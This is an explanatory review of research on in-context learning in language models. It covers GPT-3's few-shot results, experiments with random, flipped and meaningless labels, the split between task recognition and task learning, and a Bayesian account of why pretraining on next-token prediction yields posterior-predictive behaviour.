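# In-context learning: does pretraining produce a general learner?

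## What is in-context learning, and what would make it a learning algorithm?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to do a task better because of examples or other information in its input, with no change to the model's weights. The term became common with large language models, which can often translate, classify or reformat text after being given a few worked examples. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues describe a split between researchers who attribute in-context learning to the memorisation of vast amounts of data and researchers who think a real algorithm develops inside the model.

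### Frozen weights and a prompt

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens so far. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the tokens which actually come next in a large body of text become as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

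Nothing in this formula mentions tasks or examples. Once pretraining is over, the developers stop updating the weights, and a user gives the model a text to continue, the prompt. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, offer about the shortest useful specimen:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

Each completed line is a demonstration, which consists of an input and its output (often called the label). The rule that assigns outputs to inputs is the input-label mapping, here English to French. A competent model puts most of its probability on "au revoir" after the last arrow. Its weights stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the hidden states change instead. These are the temporary values the network computes as it processes the prompt. Fine-tuning, the older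 method, would use thousands of translated pairs to update the weights.

Lampinen and colleagues use the term much more widely. They count any sequence task as in-context learning if the best predictor with access to earlier observations has a lower error than the best predictor that sees only the current observation and its position. This includes following an instruction, extrapolating a time series, using a mention of a river to work out which kind of "bank" a writer means, and even making a verb agree with its subject. They concede that such a broad definition may seem to make the term meaningless. But they argue that a model which reads a truly novel definition and then answers questions with it has surely learned something, and that simpler uses of context differ from this only by small steps. That seems fair, but a model can be very good at verb agreement and unable to learn anything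 else from its context. They also stress that training on such tasks does not guarantee learning that generalises. Claims about a learning algorithm are easiest to check in the narrower case, where demonstrations have to convey a mapping.

### What GPT-3 showed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) drew wide attention to that narrower case. The OpenAI team trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), on 300 billion tokens each, and named the largest GPT-3. They then froze the weights and tested the models in three conditions. Zero-shot prompts contained an instruction but no demonstrations, one-shot prompts added a single demonstration, and few-shot prompts included as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

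The table gives scores for the smallest and largest models on four tests. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, SuperGLUE averages eight language-understanding tasks, and in LAMBADA the model has to supply the last word of a passage. In the cycled-letters task, it has to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably".

| Test (demonstrations in the few-shot prompt) | Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
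|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (64) | 125 million | 4.15 | 4.19 | 6.96 |
| | 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| SuperGLUE (32 per task) | 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| | 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| LAMBADA (15) | 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| | 175 billion | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Cycled letters (100) | 125 million | 0.62 | 1.67 | 4.63 |
| | 175 billion | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |

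These scores are now outdated, but the pattern in them started the debate. Larger models did better in every condition and usually gained more from demonstrations. Across 42 benchmarks combined, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy did. One of the exceptions was a SuperGLUE task where the model had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 stayed at chance (49.4%) on it even with 32 demonstrations.

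The gains come from more than one source. Without demonstrations, a LAMBADA prompt doesn't indicate that exactly one word is missing, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format remove that ambiguity. The one-shot score is lower than the zero-shot score, perhaps because the models need several examples to recognise the pattern, as Brown and colleagues suggest. GPT-3 gained ten points on this task, but pretraining already trains a model to predict missing words.

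GPT-3 answered 76.9% of two-digit additions correctly with no demonstrations and 99.6% with one. It probably had not memorised the answers, at least for larger sums, because a search of the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions found only 17. Its errors also included forgotten carries, which suggests it was attempting the computation. So GPT-3 apparently had some procedure for adding, but it acquired that procedure in pretraining, and running it does not amount to learning from the prompt.

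The better candidates for learning were five word-scrambling tasks that Brown and colleagues invented to test for it. One task cycled a word's letters, and another inserted random punctuation or spaces between them. On the insertion task, GPT-3 recovered the original word 8.26% of the time with no demonstrations, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. They concluded that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", since it could hardly do them zero-shot and such artificial tasks were unlikely to occur in the training data (which they could not confirm). This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. A zero-shot failure may only mean that the instruction did not make the task clear, and on both tasks a single demonstration brought more than half of the total gain. One example is enough to show which task is meant, but gives the model very little to learn it from.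 But accuracy kept climbing well past the first example, which identifying the task does not obviously explain. No model could spell a reversed word forwards, but this is little evidence either way about learning, because the models process tokens that often span most of a word instead of individual letters.

### Two loops and a doubt

Brown and colleagues described their method as meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. They divided this into two loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which changes the weights slowly over billions of words. Ordinary text often repeats a small task within one document, such as a glossary or a column of sums. A network that uses the earlier entries to predict the later ones achieves a lower loss, so pretraining favours weights that do this. The inner loop takes place within a forward pass, as the trained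 network processes a single sequence. They use the term "in-context learning" only for the inner loop.

A footnote in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, explains that its terms are meant to be neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. The limitations section describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the test task exactly matches demonstrations in the training data. Further along, the model recognises a known task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. According to the paper, translation clearly comes from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using made-up ones seem most likely to be learned from scratch, though it is not even clear what humans learn from scratch.

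Theorists have since argued for both views. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports a prevailing hypothesis in recent theory that transformers, the architecture of most language models, learn algorithms during pretraining and execute them at inference. But Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, modelled pretraining text as a mixture of hidden tasks, proved that a model can then learn those tasks efficiently from its prompt, and concluded that in this setting in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. Both views could be correct for different models. Much of the work behind the algorithm hypothesis uses synthetic problems such as linear regression, and its results may not carry over to a network trained on web text.

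The answer matters because it sets the limit on what such a model can do. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a deployed language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but forms no new ones; in-context learning, they write, is the only part of it that adapts. If demonstrations only select from what the model stored during training, each new kind of task requires more data and more training. A learning procedure could let the model handle tasks that nobody had written down when training ended. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar contrast in small-scale experiments. The number of tasks that a plain network could fit, when it received one input at a time, was roughly proportional to its size. A large enough transformer that first read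 worked examples could handle unseen tasks after training on enough others. Training might even find a better learning procedure than people would design, as Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" about general methods gives some reason to hope.

### What counts as a learning algorithm

Linear regression is a learning algorithm in the everyday sense. It takes a set of points and returns a line, and the line then gives a prediction for any new point. More generally, a learning algorithm $A$ takes a dataset $D=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$ and returns a predictor $f_D=A(D)$. A transformer $T$ with frozen weights has the same form if the demonstrations serve as the dataset:

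$$f_D(x') = T_\theta(D, x'),$$

where $x'$ is the new input. Kirsch and colleagues define learning in this way, and of all the functions with this form they count as learning algorithms those whose predictions improve as $D$ grows.

Improving with more examples is not enough to make a model a learning algorithm. A machine could store a hundred functions and, after each example, rule out the ones that don't fit it. Its predictions would get better with every example, but no number of examples would help it predict a function that is not on its list. A learning algorithm, in the sense used here, turns a dataset into a predictor and must also work for mappings that were not fixed in advance. Kirsch and colleagues similarly distinguish task identification, where a model improves with examples only on tasks very similar to its training tasks, from a general-purpose learning algorithm, which also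 improves on significantly different ones. Their standard for a general-purpose learning algorithm is demanding, since a learner trained on images of handwritten digits should also work on images of clothing.

The mapping must not be fixed in advance, but a learning algorithm need not be able to learn every mapping. Linear regression fits only linear functions, and it still counts as a learning algorithm. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the point that test tasks must bear some relation to the pretraining tasks. Because generality comes in degrees, researchers need to establish which mappings a language model can learn as well as whether it learns.

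### What a demonstration can do

A demonstration can help in several ways, and only some of them involve learning a mapping. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning for Robots* that new evidence may identify a familiar routine, compose known relations or teach an unfamiliar rule. The same distinction applies to text. In the French prompt above, the demonstrations select a task that the model could already do. If the outputs were "BONJOUR" and "MERCI", the model would have to combine translating and capitalising, two familiar operations that it may or may not have seen together. To teach a new rule, the prompt would have to pair inputs with outputs in a way that the model could not have predicted from anything in its training.

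In practice, it is hard to show that a model has learned a new rule. A sceptic can nearly always redescribe the rule as a combination of old ones, because people build new rules from existing concepts. Arbitrary labels, such as 1 for a dog and 2 for a cat, avoid this problem because the model can get them only from the prompt. But if the question repeats an input from the prompt, the model can answer by copying the matching label. The clearest evidence that a model has learned a new rule would be correct answers on new inputs, under a mapping that it had not stored and could not guess.

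### Four tests

No single experiment settles which of these is going on, but four tests narrow it down.

1. Accuracy should depend on correct labels. If the demonstrations supply the mapping, wrong labels ought to do damage, and experiments in which random labels left accuracy largely intact are therefore awkward for the learning view. Passing this test proves less than failing it, since correct labels can also help to identify a stored task.
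2. Accuracy should improve with more examples. Striking tasks off a list produces improvement too, but the gains should dry up once one candidate is left, whereas a learner can go on refining its predictor.
3. The model should succeed on mappings absent from its training. This is the most direct test, and for models trained on the web the hardest to run, because researchers can rarely show that a mapping occurs nowhere in the data. Small transformers trained from scratch avoid the problem, at the price of being far from a real language model.
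4. Performance should hold up when the inputs change in kind, that is, when they are out-of-distribution. A procedure that works only on inputs like those of its training may be a learning algorithm, but a narrow one.

The tests provide stronger evidence in combination. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The best options at test time were the opposite of those in training, yet the agent did better as its context grew, with its parameters frozen. Memorising the training tasks cannot explain this improvement, because memorised answers would have led it to the wrong options. The agent therefore passes both the test of more examples and the test of unseen mappings. But it was trained and tested only on bandit problems, so the result doesn't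 show how well it would do on another kind of problem.

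## Do the labels in the examples matter?

A classifier trained on randomly labelled data normally learns nothing useful. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that language models did almost as well when the demonstrations in a prompt had random labels as when they had correct ones. A model that learns the input-label mapping from its demonstrations should do much worse with random labels. Later researchers repeated the experiment with larger models, other measures and other kinds of wrong label, and got rather different results.

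### The random-label experiment

Min and colleagues used six language models. The smallest were GPT-2 Large and MetaICL, with 774 million parameters each, and the largest was GPT-3, with 175 billion. GPT-J and two models from the fairseq family lay in between. MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on many labelled datasets, which gave it practice in predicting labels from demonstrations. Each model made its predictions by two methods. The direct method picks the label $y$ that is most probable after the demonstrations and the new input $x$. The channel method turns this round and picks the label after which the input itself is most probable:

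$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat{y}_{\text{direct}} &= \arg\max_y P(y\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x)\\
\hat{y}_{\text{channel}} &= \arg\max_y P(x\mid y_1,x_1,\dots,y_k,x_k,y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The 26 datasets covered sentiment analysis, hate speech detection, question answering and similar tasks. Sixteen required classification and ten were multiple-choice. GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model ran on only six, for lack of resources. A prompt contained 16 demonstrations, either with correct labels or with labels the researchers picked at random from the possible answers. As a baseline, they also ran the models with no demonstrations.

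Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly every model's score by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The classification scores are macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally, and the multiple-choice scores are accuracy. MetaICL's score dropped by less than one point, even though it had been trained to use demonstrations.

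Some random labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. The effect of labels also varied by dataset. On one dataset of financial news sentences, even random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

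Adding demonstrations beyond eight barely raised scores, whether the labels were correct or random. This also counts against learning, at least in these models. But random labels may have lowered some scores only slightly because those scores were already close to chance. With the direct method, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels. Min and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and give those results less weight.

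### What the demonstrations did supply

If the pairing of inputs and labels contributes so little, something else in the demonstrations must produce the benefit. Min and colleagues changed the other ingredients one at a time, on nine of the datasets:

- **Input text.** When they replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Direct MetaICL was the exception.
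- **Label space.** When they used random English words as labels, direct models lost 5 to 16 points. Channel models lost at most 2, probably because they only read the label and never have to produce it.
- **Format.** When they listed only the inputs, or only the labels, the demonstrations became about as useless as none at all, or worse.

The format helped a great deal even when it carried very little information. On the classification tasks, direct MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit when the prompt paired random sentences with random labels from the right set. Nobody could learn the task from such a prompt, but it does show what the possible answers are and where an answer should go.

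Min and colleagues say that whether the models learn at test time depends on the definition of learning. In the strict sense, learning means "capturing the input-label correspondence given in the training data", and they conclude that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt in this sense. Only this sense bears on whether pretraining produces a learning algorithm. In a broader sense, learning includes adapting to the inputs, the labels and the format, and the models did do that, since their predictions improved.

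They suggest that pretraining had already taught the models the mapping, for example that a good review goes with the word "positive". If so, in-context learning may not work on tasks whose mapping the model has not already learned. Their experiments could not settle this because all the datasets came from established natural-language benchmarks. They note that synthetic tasks may depend more on correct labels.

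### Averages and probabilities

On one dataset of hate speech, GPT-J was as much as 80 points more accurate with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, used cases like this to argue that an average over many datasets can hide large effects. For each of 17 classification datasets, they varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy $y$:

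$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s.$$

Yoo and colleagues call the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. In their setup it averaged 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. In a task with two classes, random labels leave about half of the demonstrations correct, so this slope implies a loss of roughly 15 points, several times the average that Min and colleagues reported. The main differences were that Yoo and colleagues used the direct method and measured accuracy instead of macro-F1. The slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for hate speech.

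A second measure gives the share of the total benefit that depends on correct labels:

$$\text{GLER}=\frac{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}}-y_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 80 with correct labels, 75 with random labels and 60 with no demonstrations. Demonstrations with correct labels add 20 points, and randomizing the labels removes 5 of them, so the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) is 5/20, or 0.25. The other three quarters of the benefit remains without correct labels. The GLER varied widely between datasets.

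On most datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, the model could hardly do the task even with correct labels, so incorrect labels could not lower its performance much. This explains some of the variation. Sensitivity also fell when the prompt described the task in more detail, which fits the idea that demonstrations help to identify a task, since a good description makes them less necessary. The channel method also lowered sensitivity.

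The hate speech figure may overstate how much the pairing of posts and labels matters, however. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, a prompt with wrong labels contains mostly the label for hate, and a model may repeat that label without using the pairing. Yoo and colleagues therefore reran several unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label. Sensitivity fell, but it still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX. So label frequency accounts for part of the effect, but the pairing appears to matter too.

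Accuracy is also limited because it only records whether the model gave the correct label the highest probability. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) also measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. Suppose this probability is 95% after demonstrations with correct labels and 60% after ones with random labels. In a two-class task, the model answers correctly both times, so accuracy does not change, but the log likelihood drops from −0.05 to −0.51.

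They tested models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families on nine datasets, with every number of examples that fit in the context. Testing every number needed no extra computation, because a language model predicts every token in its prompt, and its prediction for the tenth label already uses the first nine examples.

When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse. The largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, got worse on all nine datasets. Its log likelihood fell by 0.51 on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and by 0.80 on news topics, but by only 0.04 on one set of paraphrases. Some small Falcon models improved at first as they read randomly labelled examples, though correct labels still worked much better. Kossen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models recognising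 the task.

They give four possible reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little damage from random labels. Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities, and they normally stopped at 16 demonstrations, although the damage grows with more. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models are more affected by random labels. On some tasks, performance may have been close to guessing to begin with. The first two reasons seem to weaken the original conclusion most, because they mean that a model can use the labels without much visible effect on its score.

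Kossen and colleagues also built a task whose answers no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the authors and asked the models which of the two had written each one. All the models except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat guessing, and the LLaMa-2 models improved with more examples. The models could presumably already recognize features of writing style from pretraining, so they may only have had to learn which of those features distinguished the two authors. But they must have learned from the labels which features belonged to which author, because no training text could have contained that information.

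### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

Random labels follow no rule, so they cannot show whether a model would follow a new rule if the prompt contained one. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) used consistent labels instead. In one experiment they flipped the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". In another they used the labels "foo" and "bar". They wanted to see how the mapping in the prompt competes with the semantic prior, a model's expectation from pretraining about what a label such as "positive" means.

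Suppose one idealised model uses the demonstrations only to recognise the task and then relies on its semantic prior, while a second ignores what the labels mean and learns only from how inputs are paired with labels. If both score 90% with correct labels on a balanced two-class task, they should score as follows in the other conditions.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Relies only on the semantic prior | Learns only from the pairing |
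|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped (scored by the normal labels) | 90% | 10% |
| "Foo" and "bar" (scored by the new labels) | 50% | 90% |

In the flipped row, a score below 50% is evidence of learning. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers by the normal labels. A model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its high score, and one that guesses scores near 50%. To score well below 50%, a model has to tell the two classes apart and give the opposite label most of the time. Nothing in pretraining favours calling a good review negative, so the reversal has to come from the prompt.

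Wei and colleagues tested the effect of flipping labels on six two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class. Text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the InstructGPT family, averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all of them flipped. A perfect reversal would have lowered the score to 9.7%, so the model followed the new rule most of the time but not always. Small models' scores barely changed, and often stayed at or above chance even when every label was flipped. GPT-3's score fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges with scale.

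Kossen and colleagues dispute this. In their experiments, smaller models did change their predictions in response to flipped labels, and large models never fully overcame their prior preferences. Accuracy on the flipped labels rose above chance, but the models stayed less certain than with normal labels, and this gap in certainty had stopped shrinking by the time the context was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first and then made no further difference. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as overriding a prior. Wei and colleagues count a model as having done so if it gives the reversed label in most cases, whereas Kossen and colleagues expect an ideal learner, given enough examples, to become as confident about the new rule as it was about the old one.

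Kossen and colleagues also switched the rule halfway through a prompt, from normal to flipped labels or the reverse. Given equal numbers of examples of each, the models favoured the later rule. They count this as a departure from conventional learning, which treats all the data equally. They are right, but this is weak evidence against learning as such, because a procedure suited to rules that change over time should also give recent examples more weight.

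In the study by Wei and colleagues, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced the normal labels. On RTE, a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. Larger models also gained more from additional demonstrations. Meaningless labels were almost always easier than flipped ones, as one would expect, because the model has no old association to overcome.

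### The effect of instruction tuning

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as instructions, sometimes with demonstrations. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after this instruction tuning. The tuned models were better at learning from meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. With meaningless labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was 9.6 points more accurate than the PaLM model of the same size and nearly as accurate as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%.

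Both effects probably come from the same training data. The tuning examples train a model to use demonstrations, but their labels are ordinary words with their ordinary meanings, so the model also learns to rely on those meanings. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model has no such meanings to rely on, and only the training with demonstrations matters. When the labels are flipped, the stronger reliance on word meanings works against the demonstrations. Random labels barely affect MetaICL's performance, which fits this account. Min and colleagues similarly proposed that such training encourages a model to use simple features such as the format and to neglect the mapping from inputs to labels, which is harder to use.

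Instruction tuning does not always prevent a model from following flipped labels, though. The model that dropped to 22.5% belongs to an instruction-tuned family. Wei and colleagues left that family out of the comparison because they could not tell how else it differed from GPT-3.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two abilities behind these results. Task recognition means using the demonstrations to identify a task the model can already do. Task learning means inferring from the pairing a mapping that the model did not have. They define pure recognition by the condition that the pairing makes no difference:

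$$P(y\mid D,x')=P(y\mid X,Y,x').$$

Here $x'$ is the new input and $D$ contains the demonstrations as input-label pairs. $X$ and $Y$ hold the same inputs and labels as separate collections, with no information about which label belongs to which input. If the model makes the same prediction for $x'$ given $D$ as it does given $X$ and $Y$, it is only recognising the task.

Pan and colleagues then measured the two abilities separately by changing the labels. To test recognition alone, they picked labels at random from the normal set, such as "positive" and "negative". To test learning alone, they used abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, in prompts that didn't describe the task. The models tended to associate "0" with negative sentiment, so they reassigned the symbols to the classes for every prompt. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on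 16 classification datasets.

Accuracy with random labels stayed nearly flat as models grew and as prompts got longer. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored around 10 points above chance, and the smallest OPT model about 5. With abstract labels, small models did badly and did not improve with more demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the study matched their own accuracy with normal, correct labels. LLaMA-65B improved too but did not quite catch up. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment.

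Random and abstract labels separate task recognition from task learning a little less cleanly than they seem to. Random labels are evidence too, and Kossen and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that is good at learning from pairs may learn that these labels follow no rule and start to answer at random. The flat line could then hide two changes that cancel out, with larger models recognising tasks better but also being misled more by the noise. Abstract labels can make learning look more impressive than it is, because a model that has recognised a sentiment task from the reviews only needs to find out which symbol stands for which class. Pan and colleagues grant that large models may be mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which could be called an advanced form of task recognition.

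### Longer prompts and newer models

The early experiments could fit a few dozen examples at most in a prompt. When context windows grew to a million tokens, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, could give Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 examples in a single prompt. On a sentiment task with meaningless labels, accuracy was 18.2 points higher with about 2,000 examples than with a short prompt. Many examples could also override biases from pretraining. With flipped labels, the model did badly at first, but with enough examples it performed almost as well as it did with normal labels. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw may therefore have been due to their models and the length of their prompts. Some theorists describe the effect of adding examples as Bayesian updating, in which a strong prior takes many examples to overturn.

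Agarwal and colleagues found a result similar to the random-label one using longer prompts. They gave the model lists of competition mathematics problems, with or without full solutions, and tested it on 500 other problems. The lists without solutions worked as well as those with solutions, or better, though four solved problems at the end of the prompt still showed the format. They suggest that solutions may be redundant here because pretraining contained so much mathematics. In translation from English to Bemba, which models of the time handled poorly, the score rose almost continuously up to 997 sentence pairs and ended 15.3 points above the score with a single pair.

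Tests from 2025 and 2026 are less consistent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) supports the result for many examples. It repeats the flipped-label test on financial news and reports that the reversal occurs, but only after substantially more examples than a model needs to take on a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares transformers with state-space models, which compress the context into a state of fixed size, and with hybrids of the two. All of them picked up flipped labels to some extent, including models with little more than a billion parameters, and those with self-attention gained most from extra examples. This fits badly with the claim that only large models can learn flipped labels. However, the study measured improvement, and a model can improve a good deal without following the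 new rule most of the time.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion about small models, partly because of a strange measure. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero and treats it as proof that the models cannot learn inverted labels. But this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted one. When every label is inverted, no prediction can match both, so even a perfect learner would score zero. The share of predictions that matched the inverted labels is the informative figure. It was 51.6% on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is about what guessing would produce.

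Reversed answers can still be hard for a model to learn from examples in the prompt outside sentiment tasks. In one puzzle, a model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swaps "yes" and "no" and reports that in-context learning alone did very badly. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when combined with demonstrations in the prompt. The examples evidently contained the information needed to learn the new rule, but the model could use it only after fine-tuning on them.

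Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave every demonstration the same label. The task was to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat. Six base models with up to 8 billion parameters got between 51% and 86% of the dog descriptions right after a balanced prompt, but at most 12% after eight demonstrations all labeled "cat". The largest model's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. Yet Liu also reproduced the finding that random labels do little harm.

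The two findings are compatible if the labels in a prompt define the set of permitted answers. Random labels still include both "dog" and "cat", whereas eight identical labels leave only one option. Liu tested this by replacing the animal labels with nonsense words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the words from the prompt and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence that models retrieve an answer from the list instead of inferring one. That conclusion seems too strong, since a good learner would also answer "cat" after eight examples labelled "cat", and would expect another nonsense word after eight nonsense words. The experiment does confirm Min and colleagues' finding about the label space, using models released years later.

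### What indifference to labels can show

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, proposed that the effect of a wrong label depends on whether the model recognises the task and whether the prompt contains an example similar to the test question. To judge recognition, they decoded the model's hidden states at the label tokens into words. For example, when a prompt paired countries with their capitals, they checked how highly "capital" ranked. They tested eight models with up to 40 billion parameters.

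When a model recognised the task and no example resembled the question, random labels reduced performance only a little, and a single demonstration provided most of the benefit. One would expect Min and colleagues' result under these conditions. When the model did not recognise the task, it copied the label of the most similar example, so wrong labels reduced performance severely. In one extreme case, Zhao and colleagues placed the test question itself in the prompt with a wrong label. Among models that recognised the task, smaller ones tended to repeat the wrong label, while larger ones more often relied on their prior knowledge.

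Indifference to labels on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to learn. A French speaker who translates "goodbye" correctly after reading a list of wrong translations may still be able to learn Basque. Random labels hardly affected the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the experiments of Min and colleagues. In those of Pan and colleagues, the same model matched its normal accuracy with abstract labels after 16 examples, and it could only have learned what those labels meant from their pairing with the inputs. So a model can ignore the mapping in a prompt when it already has a good answer, even if it is able to use that mapping. The random-label results do show that good few-shot scores on familiar benchmarks are not, by themselves, evidence of learning.

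Sensitivity to labels is also limited evidence that a model learns from its examples, because the model may be repeating the most common label or copying the label of an example that resembles the question. Copying from similar examples can be a form of learning, since the nearest-neighbour method, a standard learning algorithm, works this way. But it works only as well as the model's measure of similarity, which for film reviews comes from pretraining, since the model can already distinguish praise from complaint before it reads the labels "foo" and "bar".

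Numerical tasks remove most of this help. Wei and colleagues generated points with 16 random whole-number coordinates and labelled each by whether it fell above or below a threshold, without revealing the equation. After 16 examples of each class, the largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19 percentage points on new examples, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. Agarwal and colleagues used 64 coordinates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the prompt grew from a few examples to 512. A model's training data may have included problems of this kind, but the model can get the particular boundary only from the labels.

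## Is recognising a known task different from learning a new one?

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning as separate abilities. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a single calculation can produce both. The model starts with a prior, which gives each possible task a probability, and revises those probabilities using the demonstrations. Whether the result looks like recognition or learning depends on which tasks the prior contains.

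### Why log loss favours averaging over tasks

Suppose that every pretraining document comes from some task $t$, that a share $p(t)$ of documents come from each task, and that nothing in a document names its task. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain what a network learns from such documents if training rewards it only for predicting the next token. Their derivation covers whole sequences. For a single label it goes like this:

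1. Take all the places in the data where the same demonstrations $D$ and the same new input $x$ have just appeared. Let $p(y\mid x,D)$ be the frequency with which label $y$ comes next, and $q(y)$ the probability the model gives it. The model's average loss at these places is
$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\log q(y)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$
The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are equal. The model therefore has the lowest loss when it reproduces the true frequencies.
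2. These places belong to documents from different tasks. If a share $p(t\mid D)$ of them belongs to task $t$, and the new input alone gives no clue to the task, the true frequency is
$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_t p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D).$$
3. Bayes' rule gives the shares. If the examples are independent once the task is fixed, $p(t\mid D)\propto p(t)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,t)$.

The formula in the second step is the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all the tasks and gives most weight to those that fit the demonstrations. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because any other way of predicting has a higher loss. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) credits the result to Ortega and colleagues (2019) and applies it using short computer programs as the tasks.

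The derivation assumes that the network can represent the right distribution and that training finds it. Both assumptions seem to hold in small, controlled experiments. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers matched exact posteriors to within a fraction of a bit. On one task, the error grew smoothly as sequences extended beyond the training length, which suggests that the network uses a procedure it can keep repeating. Researchers can also apply the derivation deliberately by choosing a prior, sampling datasets from it and training a network to predict held-out labels, as in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021).

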